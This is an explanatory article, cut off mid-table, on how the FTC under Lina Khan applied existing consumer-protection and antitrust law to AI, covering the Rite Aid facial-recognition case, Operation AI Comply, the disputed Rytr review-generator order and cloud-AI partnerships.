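# Lina Khan's FTC and the position that there is no AI exemption from existing law

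## The law the FTC relied on and the claim it made in 2023

Under Lina Khan, its chair from June 2021 to January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the position that existing consumer-protection and antitrust laws apply to artificial intelligence as they do to any other product or business practice. This position is known as "no AI exemption", a phrase Khan used in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Congress had passed no general law on AI. It is an enforcement policy, in which officials announced how they interpreted their powers and which cases they meant to bring, and no court established it as a rule.

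Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition and later made it responsible for consumer protection too. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission* (2022) chapter, five commissioners run the agency. The president appoints them to seven-year terms with the Senate's consent and picks the chair, and no more than three may come from one party. The chair directs the staff, but the commission votes on whether to bring a case. President Biden nominated Khan, a law professor at Columbia, in 2021. She was known for an article on Amazon's market power and as a leader of the neo-Brandeisian school, which treats concentrated private power as a harm in itself. The Senate confirmed her that June, and Biden made her chair the same day.

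### What Section 5 forbids

Most of the position rests on one sentence in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress kept the words general on purpose. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC commissioners explained that any list of forbidden practices would soon have gone out of date or left loopholes. This history supports Khan's claim well, since a law that never listed technologies doesn't need to be amended when a new one arrives.

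The Act has its own exemptions, which still apply when a company uses AI. Banks, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers (such as telephone companies) and most nonprofits are wholly or partly exempt from Section 5. Other regulators oversee a bank that uses an algorithm to turn down borrowers.

The FTC set out the three elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. Second, those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims its pitch at a particular group, the FTC judges the pitch from that group's viewpoint. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product (FTC, 2016). Intent is not an element. The test also does not depend on the technology, so it applies to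 a false accuracy figure for a neural network just as it does to a false mileage figure for a car.

Unfairness is harder to prove. Since 1994 the FTC has been able to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress took this test from the 1980 letter, in which the commissioners explained how they would apply it. Substantial injury usually means lost money, but unwarranted risks to health and safety can also count. Emotional harm and "trivial or merely speculative" harms ordinarily do not. A small harm to many people may be enough, and so may a significant risk of concrete harm. The commissioners promised that when weighing benefits they would also consider the burdens of their own remedies, including weaker incentives to innovate.

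AI fits parts of this test well. People whom a scoring system screens out of a job or an apartment often do not know that the system exists, so they can hardly avoid it. But in 1994 Congress also barred the FTC from using established public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, though the agency may still consider it as evidence. To challenge a biased algorithm as unfair, the FTC therefore has to show the injury and cannot rely on the nation's civil rights laws alone.

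The three-part test does not apply to the FTC's separate power over unfair methods of competition. In 2015 the FTC had adopted a policy of using this power under a standard close to the "rule of reason", the method by which antitrust courts weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Khan led the withdrawal of that policy in 2021, according to JD Supra. In November 2022 the FTC replaced it with a policy asserting that Section 5 reaches beyond the Sherman and Clayton Acts, the main antitrust statutes, according to the National Law Review. The vote was 3–1. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Trade Commission Announces Expanded Enforcement Authority Under Section 5* (2022) reports that the dissenting commissioner, Christine Wilson, likened the new policy to the Monopoly card that sends a player directly to jail. So by 2023 "existing law" included both consumer protection tests that had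 been stable for decades and a recent, disputed reading of Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition.

### What the agency can order

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge. If it wins, it issues a cease-and-desist order, which the company can appeal to a federal court of appeals. The order carries no fine, but the company can be fined if it violates the order. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC raises for inflation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as another violation.

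Most companies settle instead by signing a consent order, which binds them to the FTC's terms without a trial and usually without an admission of wrongdoing. The FTC has relied heavily on these orders in AI, but they give it less power over other companies than a win in a contested case. After such a win, the FTC can seek penalties from *other* companies that knowingly engage in the same conduct. Congress excluded consent orders from that provision, so a settlement with one AI company may alarm the rest of the industry but does not bind it.

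For decades the FTC also had a faster way to recover money. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it go straight to a federal court for an injunction, and many courts had held that judges could order refunds at the same time. McGuireWoods' *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Federal Trade Commission’s Restitution Authority* recounts one such case, in which a district court ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. Tucker's company appealed, and on April 22, 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not refunds or the surrender of profits.

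The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes the FTC's remaining ways to obtain money. For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC must now finish an administrative case and then file a second suit under Section 19. It has three years from the violation to do so, and it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is easier to prove for outright fraud than for a carelessly tested algorithm. The FTC can still collect penalties from companies that violate earlier orders, certain rules, or some other statutes, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

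### The position before the slogan

The ruling made non-monetary remedies more valuable. The FTC already had an unusual one in model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to destroy algorithms it built from data it should not have collected or used. The FTC first imposed it in 2019 on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

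The second case concerned Everalbum, the developer of a photo-storage app called Ever. The company had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default and could not be turned off for users outside three US states and the European Union, and that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Legally, this was a plain case of a broken promise. The FTC announced the settlement in January 2021, before Khan arrived and while a Republican still chaired the agency, and finalized it in May by a 4–0 vote.

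The next case, in March 2022, was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Its Kurbo app tracked the food intake, activity and weight of children as young as eight, and the FTC (2022) alleged that the company had collected their data without parents' permission. The commissioners voted 5–0 to refer the case. WW had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million. The charge came under COPPA, which allowed a fine that Section 5 alone would not have.

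FTC staff had meanwhile put the general argument in writing. On April 19, 2021, under Acting Chairwoman Rebecca Slaughter, the agency published *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company’s use of AI* (2021), business guidance that built, as Hunton noted, on a document from April 2020. It named three statutes that already covered AI. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to some algorithms that deny people work, housing, credit or insurance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Section 5, on the staff's reading, would prohibit selling or using a racially biased algorithm. This was the boldest of the three readings, because Section 5 does not mention race or discrimination against people. The staff wrote that companies should hold themselves accountable or "be ready for the FTC to do it for you", a line that EPIC's *FTC* (2021) summary highlighted.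 The *AMG* ruling came three days later. Lawyers at K&L Gates told clients that it cast doubt on how far the agency could enforce the guidance, but that injunctions, bad publicity and legal costs were reason enough to comply.

### The joint statement of April 2023

On April 25, 2023, Khan and the heads of three other federal bodies made this their joint position. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in the FTC press release. The other signatories were Chopra, by then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Kristen Clarke, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; and Charlotte Burrows, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination.

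*Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, defines "automated systems" very broadly, as software and algorithmic processes, "including AI", that automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions. A simple formula for scoring loan applicants would qualify, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its product is not really AI.

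Each agency then pointed to powers it already had and, for the most part, to something it had already done with them:

- The CFPB enforces consumer finance law. It had told lenders in a circular of May 2022 that they must still explain a refusal of credit when the technology behind it is complex, opaque or new.
- The Civil Rights Division had filed a brief in federal court arguing that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants.
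- The EEOC had published advice on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software.
- The FTC cited Section 5 and the model-deletion orders. It had also warned that a company might break the law by using tools with discriminatory effects, by making AI claims it could not substantiate, or by releasing AI without first assessing and reducing the risks.

The officials traced discrimination to three sources. Training data may be unrepresentative, contain errors or carry the bias of past decisions, and a system can also use stand-ins for race or sex in data that mention neither. Many models are "black boxes", so even the developer may not be able to tell whether the results are fair. Developers may also misjudge who will use a system, or for what. Because none of these problems requires an intent to discriminate, the argument depends on laws that cover discriminatory effects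 as well as motives, and on the FTC's less settled view that Section 5 is one of them.

According to a note at the end, the document creates no new rights or obligations, is not final agency action, and cannot be enforced. This is consistent with the agencies' claim, because if existing laws already apply to AI, the statement doesn't need to add anything to them. But it also meant that companies had nothing in the statement to challenge in court, so judges had no occasion to decide whether the agencies were right.

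A longer version, the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), followed in April 2024. It has ten signatories from nine agencies, of which the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor were new. The FTC's entry added its ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. The definition and the disclaimer stayed the same.

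### Khan's essay and its history lesson

A week after the joint statement, which dealt mostly with discrimination, Khan (2023) applied the same position to a wider set of harms in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here’s How*, an essay for the *New York Times*. She began with market power. A handful of companies control the cloud services, computing power and data that AI start-ups need, she wrote, and could use that control to shut out rivals. Software that sets prices could help competitors collude, or let a seller charge each customer a different price. She expected AI to make fraud cheaper and more convincing, through tailored phishing emails, fake reviews and cloned voices, and she said the FTC would look beyond the scammers to "the upstream firms that are enabling them". She also listed discrimination and the training of models on private emails and chats. In her view, the legal authority to address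 all of these harms already existed.

Khan drew her lesson from the rise of Facebook and Google in the mid-2000s. Services that looked free turned out to depend on surveillance of their users, and a few companies secured their dominance by buying or locking out challengers. Khan argued that this was not inevitable because policy choices had shaped it, and that officials now faced a similar choice early enough to make it differently. She cited two older cases as evidence that intervention can help innovation. IBM, under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, began to sell its software separately from its hardware, which helped create an independent software industry. AT&T had to open its patents to others.

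The examples show old statutes reaching new technology, but both grew out of Justice Department action under the Sherman Act, so they reveal little about what the FTC could do with Section 5. The platform story also partly undercuts Khan's argument, because Section 5 was already law throughout the years when, on her account, things went wrong. She was promising more willingness to use it. Critics wanted specifics. A short reply in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* complained of having missed both the regulatory issue and the "here's how" part.

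### Severe misuse

Another complaint was that the agenda left out much larger harms. Many of the warnings in spring 2023 were about AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that escapes human control. Fortune (2023) opened its report on the essay by contrasting fears that AI might overpower its creators with Khan's "more immediate" worry about a few powerful companies. Two weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate panel to create a new agency to license the most capable models. Neither the joint statement nor the essay mentions weapons. The 2024 version of the statement added the Department of Homeland Security, an obvious agency to address them, but its entry mentions AI safety and security only in passing and is otherwise about the department's own use of AI and civil rights.

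Existing law would have answered more of the complaint than one might expect, at least on paper. If a developer falsely advertised that its model refuses to help with weapons, and the claim mattered to customers, that would be deception. The ban on unfair practices can also cover distributing a product dangerously. The commissioners' 1980 letter cites a case against Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. That is fairly similar to releasing a hazardous model with weak safeguards, since the children had not bought anything and the company had not meant to hurt them.

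The FTC would first need evidence that a particular model made a particular kind of attack likely, or a court could dismiss the harm as speculative. In 2023 that evidence was limited and disputed. The FTC would also have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits. Another difficulty is that a criminal using the model, rather than the model itself, would directly cause the injury. The same letter suggests that the FTC might not act where another agency has primary responsibility for health or safety. The FTC had once declined to act on aerosol propellants because better-qualified bodies were studying them.

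The bigger problem is timing, because the FTC has no power to approve a model before its release. It can ask a court to stop a company that "is about to violate" the law, but only if it finds out in time, and AI developers had no general duty to tell it what they were building. Otherwise it acts after the fact, with an order about future conduct and, since *AMG*, often without recovering money for victims. That may be tolerable for a misleading advertisement, but it is a poor way to deal with an attack that kills thousands of people. Criminal law has the same limitation, even though making a biological weapon was already a federal crime, with or without a chatbot's help.

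Khan could fairly reply that Congress had charged her agency with protecting consumers and competition, not national security. The Biden administration addressed national security through a different kind of existing law, which the FTC did not administer. The administration's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

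The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?* also tried to join the two agendas. It called preventing monopoly an "essential first step" and praised Khan for preparing to act. Competition might keep any one company from holding too much power over the technology, but it does little to stop a malicious customer, who would have more suppliers to choose from and would need only one of them to be careless.

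## The consumer-protection cases, from Rite Aid to Operation AI Comply

Eight months after the joint statement, the FTC sued Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* called it the agency's first Section 5 action over alleged algorithmic bias. The case was a serious test of the claim that a 1914 statute could deal with AI because, unlike Everalbum, Rite Aid had told its customers nothing about the system and so had broken no promise to them.

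### Rite Aid's watchlist

In its complaint of December 19, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid ran the system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Employees added people they suspected of a crime to a watchlist, which the company called enrollment. Each entry held a photo and, where known, a name, a year of birth and a description of what the person had supposedly done. The photos came from security cameras, employees' phones, driver's licenses and occasionally news reports. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

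Cameras then photographed everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist. The software gave each possible match a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the two photos were to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their work phones. The alert showed both photos and an instruction but usually not the score, so employees could not tell whether a match had barely passed the threshold. The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

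Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. The FTC inferred many more from geography. In those months the system produced over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. A photo that Bronx staff uploaded in May 2020 produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 percent of the company's total in that time, and more than 99 percent of the photo's alerts came from the Los Angeles area. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant alert for the same entry that one person could not plausibly have caused both. Other distant alerts could have been correct, since people travel.

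Poor photos were one cause. A vendor had warned Rite Aid that photo quality was "extremely important", and the company's rules called for even lighting and a face turned to the camera. But an employee told a vendor that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many crimes happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. Rite Aid also never tested the software's accuracy before installing it or asked either of its two vendors for test results. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

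About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The evidence that the software worked worse for some groups was less direct, because Rite Aid had not tracked errors by race or sex and the FTC relied on confidence scores. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, and low scores were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group and for entries with typically female names. In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake.

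Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement quoted in The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, the company said the system was a pilot program in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot before the FTC began investigating. The FTC alleged that the company stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent, and Reuters published an investigation in 2020. The case settled, so no judge ruled on which account was correct.

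### The unfairness test applied

The FTC charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice, so its complaint had to cover injury, avoidability and benefits.

Some of the injuries were plainly substantial. Employees acting on false matches searched an 11-year-old girl, kept people from buying medicine and called the police on innocent customers. But much of what customers complained about was humiliation, which ordinarily does not count as substantial injury. The agency pleaded both kinds of harm. Because the statute also covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury, the agency didn't have to show that every false match led to a confrontation.

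Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to them or to the media, so customers could hardly avoid it. A sign at the door would have let people shop elsewhere, but a shopper still could not have known that her face resembled a stranger's photo.

The FTC covered benefits in one sentence, stating that they did not outweigh the harms. Preventing theft is a real benefit, and the complaint contains no estimate of how much theft the system prevented. That omission matters less because the FTC objected to using the technology "without taking reasonable steps" against false matches, not to facial recognition itself. The benefit to weigh is then whatever Rite Aid saved by failing to test the software, reject bad photos or train its staff properly.

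The FTC cited race and sex in its charge as evidence of who was most likely to be harmed. It did not plead discrimination as a separate violation, so it avoided the unsettled question of whether Section 5 forbids discrimination.

### The settlement and what became of it

A second count alleged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data-security settlement, in which it agreed, among other things, to vet outside companies that received personal information and to document its security program. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had shared such information with more than 420 providers since 2017 and had often assessed their security only in calls and meetings, without keeping written evidence. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the FTC brought the case, and although the violation could have led to a fine, Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) points out that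 the company did not have to pay one.

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance, in stores or online, for five years. As in the earlier model-deletion cases, the company had to destroy the photos and videos it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell third parties to delete what they had received.

The order set conditions for any other biometric security system during the ban, and for facial recognition afterward. According to the FTC, Rite Aid would need solid proof of a system's accuracy before deploying it, and would have to shut it down if it had reason to believe errors were contributing to a risk of harm. It would have to post clear notices and write individually to everyone it added to a watchlist or took action against. It would also have to run a program to monitor for harms that fell disproportionately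 on people because of race, sex, age or disability, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted other companies to treat these terms as "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". The terms came from a consent order, so they could not legally set a baseline for other companies. Bedoya also urged legislators who wanted stronger protections against biometric surveillance to write them into law, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies Deploying Facial Recognition Continue to Be Watched*. His call for legislation is consistent with "no AI exemption", because a law can apply to a technology and still protect people less than it should.

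The commission's three members, Khan, Rebecca Slaughter and Bedoya, voted 3–0. All were Democrats, and the two Republican seats were empty until 2024, so the vote did not show bipartisan support. The three commissioners had warned companies about such systems that May in their *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*.

The order needed approval from the bankruptcy court and a federal district court, and the FTC had to modify its 2010 order. The FTC's page for the lawsuit, *Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid Corporation*, still lists the case as pending, while its page for the 2010 case, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, shows the new terms as in force. The ban changed little at Rite Aid, which had stopped using the technology in 2020. The company left bankruptcy in September 2024 and filed again in May 2025, according to The Inquirer (2025). It closed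 its last 89 stores that fall, as Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*.

### Operation AI Comply

Over the following months the FTC brought several smaller cases in which AI was part of a sales pitch. In one, it alleged that NGL Labs had claimed to use AI to moderate an anonymous messaging app and had unlawfully marketed the app to children. On September 25, 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five more actions under the name Operation AI Comply, and Khan repeated her "no AI exemption" line. By then Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson had filled the Republican seats, so the votes were a better measure of agreement between the parties.

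| Company | Main allegation | Money | Vote | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | False earnings claims | At least $25 million in consumer losses | 5–0 | Temporarily halted by a court; lawsuit continuing |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | False earnings claims | Up to $35,000 per online store; no total given | 5–0 | Temporarily halted by a court; lawsuit continuing |
| FBA Machine | False earnings claims | More than $15.9 million in consumer losses | 5–0 | Temporarily halted by a court; lawsuit continuing |
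| DoNotPay | Untested claims about a "robot lawyer" | $193,000 payment | 5–0 | Proposed settlement |
| Rytr | Supplying a tool for fake reviews | No payment | 3–2 | Proposed settlement |

Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold people online stores that would supposedly earn them a large income with the help of AI. Ascend promised five-figure monthly earnings by the second year, and FBA Machine's salespeople called its offer "risk-free". The FTC alleged that the profits rarely or never came. Julia Solomon Ensor, an FTC lawyer, wrote in a blog post for businesses that "a lie in robot's clothing is still a lie". It hardly mattered whether the software really used AI, because the same earnings claims would have been just as deceptive in an advertisement for vending machines.

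As Ensor (2024) explained in *Operation AI Comply*, the FTC also charged all three with violating the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers to disclose certain information to buyers, and the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which protects customers' right to post honest reviews. Ascend and FBA Machine allegedly threatened customers who criticized them, and Ecommerce Empire Builders used contracts that forbade negative reviews. The extra charges were useful because the *AMG* ruling does not stop the FTC from seeking refunds in federal court when a company breaks such a rule.

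The DoNotPay case came closer to being about what an AI system can do. The company sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers that they could "sue for assault without a lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any attorneys. DoNotPay also claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address.

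The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it, so DoNotPay's lack of testing was enough to support the case, and the agency did not have to prove how good an AI lawyer could be. The settlement required DoNotPay to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and to stop claiming that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence. The company could still sell the chatbot. Ferguson supported the case, even though on the same day he objected strongly to the Rytr case, which he saw as an attempt to regulate AI.

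### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", generated product reviews. A user entered a name, a title or some keywords, chose a tone and a level of creativity, and received up to three drafts. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month.

In its complaint *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC objected that Rytr's tool made up details. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of a roofing company and got one whose author claimed to be "a roofer by trade".

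The company's records also showed that some subscribers had generated far more reviews than an honest customer could need. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 630 had each generated more than 100. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, or more than 1,200 a day. Another generated over 83,000 reviews for moving and packing services.

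The FTC charged Rytr with supplying its users with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that makes a firm liable for giving others the tool for deceiving consumers. It also charged the company with unfairness. The three Democrats in the majority argued that fake reviews cause people to waste money on poor products and honest competitors to lose sales, and that readers cannot tell such reviews from real ones. They saw no offsetting benefit, because they believed the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

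### The dispute over tools that others misuse

Neither dissenter defended fake reviews. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the majority had applied the first theory well beyond its historical use. That theory began with *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The company claimed that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the truth. The Court still held it responsible because it had given the retailers the means to defraud their customers.

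Ferguson divided the later cases into two groups. In some, the product was itself deceptive or had no real use except to break the law, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. In others, the supplier made false statements that someone else repeated to consumers, as the organizers of pyramid schemes do. He argued that Rytr fit neither group because the company had made no false statement to anyone and an honest customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. If a possible illegal use were enough, makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. He cited the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* ruling, which protected the sale of video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, even though customers could also use them to copy television programs illegally.

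Ferguson accepted that a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses could sometimes be liable, but only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. The FTC had recently taken this view. In 2022 it proposed a rule against supplying the means to impersonate businesses and government agencies, and commenters warned that the rule would punish unwitting suppliers. The agency dropped the provision and proposed a new version with a knowledge requirement. Ferguson also raised the First Amendment, because Rytr's product helped people write.

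Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on unfairness. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits, such as saving time. Even an invented detail might be useful, because a dog owner who read the draft about shedding might remember that the shampoo had actually made it worse and correct the review. She objected to the remedy as well, because it banned honest drafting help along with fraud.

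Her broader complaint was that the FTC was using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, while other companies changed their behavior for fear of being the next target. This is a weakness of relying on consent orders, and it also applies to Rite Aid, although the evidence of harm there was much stronger.

The dissenters were right that the FTC should have looked harder for a published review, since it had the text of some reviews and could have searched for it online. But the law only requires the FTC to show that harm is likely, not that it has already happened. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, and Holyoak's example of a forgetful dog owner does little to explain it.

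The claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use is less certain, and whether it was true was probably the most important factual question in the case. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if it were. The answer depends partly on whether one counts reviews or users. The 24 heaviest users produced at least 240,000 reviews, so mass production may well have accounted for most of the output. But the FTC did not say how many subscribers had used the tool for just one or two reviews. If thousands had, most users may have been honest.

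The FTC might have been able to bring a narrower case based on what Rytr knew. The figures came from Rytr's own records, so the FTC could have argued that the company had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing, which would have come close to meeting Ferguson's standard. The majority did not make this argument, and as Holyoak noted, it did not allege that Rytr tracked how people used their drafts. Such a case could have led to an order requiring Rytr to limit how much users could generate or to cut off suspicious accounts, and the dog owner could have kept using the tool for her drafts.

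Outside groups also disagreed. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to approve the settlement, arguing that the tool would likely be used for fraudulent reviews. It observed that Rytr's form had few fields for product facts but several controls for tone and creativity, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. Truth in Advertising (2024) similarly argued that users did not have to enter anything about their own experience. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, objected in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the agency was exceeding its authority and that the theory would harm providers of tools with many uses.

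The order was narrower than some of these warnings suggested. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), it barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to" generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could still sell a general writing assistant, even one that would write a review if asked. The FTC's reasoning therefore posed a greater risk to makers of general-purpose chatbots than the order did.

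### Why only Rytr split the commission

The unfairness test helps explain the votes, even though the FTC brought the other four cases mainly as deception. A commissioner could condemn the conduct in those four cases without taking any view on AI. In the online-store cases, customers had already lost millions of dollars. They could not avoid the loss because they had no way to check the promised earnings in advance, and the false promises had no benefit worth protecting. DoNotPay's customers had also paid for a service because of claims that the company had not tested.

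In Rytr, the commissioners disagreed about two of the three elements. The majority inferred injury from the number of reviews, but Holyoak wanted evidence that some had reached consumers. She also saw several benefits where the majority saw none. The remaining element was fairly clear, since people reading a convincing fake review can't easily protect themselves.

The underlying difference was that Rytr's drafts could mislead a shopper only if a user chose to post them, whereas Ascend's own salespeople made the false promises and Rite Aid's own employees threw people out of its stores. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC had not sued the comparable suppliers, the two vendors that provided the facial recognition software while disclaiming its accuracy.

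The commission made the Rytr order final in December 2024, again by a 3–2 vote, after receiving eight public comments. A commission led by Ferguson set the order aside a year later.

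## The antitrust side: market power in AI, 2023 to 2026

The cases against Rite Aid, DoNotPay and Rytr were about harm to consumers, but Khan had made her name in antitrust, where she sided with the Neo-Brandeisians in a long dispute over the law's purpose. Since the late 1970s, US courts have mostly followed the consumer-welfare standard, promoted by scholars associated with the University of Chicago. Under this standard, judges ask whether a merger or business practice is likely to hurt consumers, and in practice they look mainly for higher prices or lower output. Neo-Brandeisians think this misses too much, and want enforcers to protect rivals' chance to compete and to worry about a company's power over suppliers, workers and politics even when its prices are low.

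Khan (2017) argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* that a company can build dominance long before it charges more. Her test case was Amazon, which had given up profits for years to grow. Its customers enjoyed the low prices, so a price-based test showed little harm. Courts rarely condemn below-cost pricing, because since 1993 the Supreme Court has required proof that the company was likely to recoup its losses later. Khan thought a platform could recoup them in ways a judge would overlook, such as by raising the price of something else. Amazon also ran the marketplace where its competitors sold their goods, and could use what it learned there to undercut them.

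Khan considered two remedies. Enforcers could return to older antitrust principles, or the government could accept Amazon's dominance and impose common-carrier duties, like those that made railroads serve all customers on fair terms. The second remedy would generally require new legislation, so her own program for digital platforms went further than existing law.

Critics doubted that Khan had found a real problem. Econlib's *Should Antitrust Be Used Against Amazon* praised her survey of the case law but found a "glaring hole" in her account of predatory pricing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* examined her main examples, including the price war that preceded Amazon's purchase of the owner of Diapers.com, and concluded that Amazon's pricing had benefited consumers. It called her reforms "unnecessary and harmful". The disagreement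 depends largely on whether courts can tell a price cut that destroys competition from an ordinary discount. If they can't, a stricter rule would needlessly make some goods more expensive.

### From Amazon to AI

Khan saw a similar double role in AI, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers and also build models that compete with theirs. In her May 2023 essay, she warned that companies in this position could shut out rivals. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) later described the inputs to AI development in more detail.

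Chips were scarce, and changing suppliers was hard because software written for one type of chip often does not run on another. Nvidia's widely used CUDA platform works only with Nvidia's chips. The cloud companies also design chips but only rent them out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Companies with large platforms also had data that outsiders could not collect, and few engineers knew how to train the biggest models.

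The big technology companies had found ways to hire AI talent without buying the start-ups. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of an AI start-up (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively) and licensed its technology. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Companies must notify the government before certain large mergers, but a hiring and licensing deal may not count as one. Khan had worried about gaps in these reporting rules since 2021, when an FTC study found that five technology companies had made 616 acquisitions they did not have to report.

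Khan also supported open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. At an event for start-ups in July 2024, she argued that these models could free small companies from depending on closed developers and cloud providers. A start-up with its own copy does not have to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw access, though it still needs chips to run the model. Support for open weights is the part of Khan's competition policy that is hardest to reconcile with worries about severe misuse, because a developer cannot recall the weights or cut off a dangerous user.

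### The partnership study

In January 2024 the commission ordered five companies to supply information about three partnerships. This was a 6(b) study, in which the commission compels companies to answer questions for research without accusing them of anything. Staff published their report on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment | Some publicly known terms |
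|---|---|---|---|
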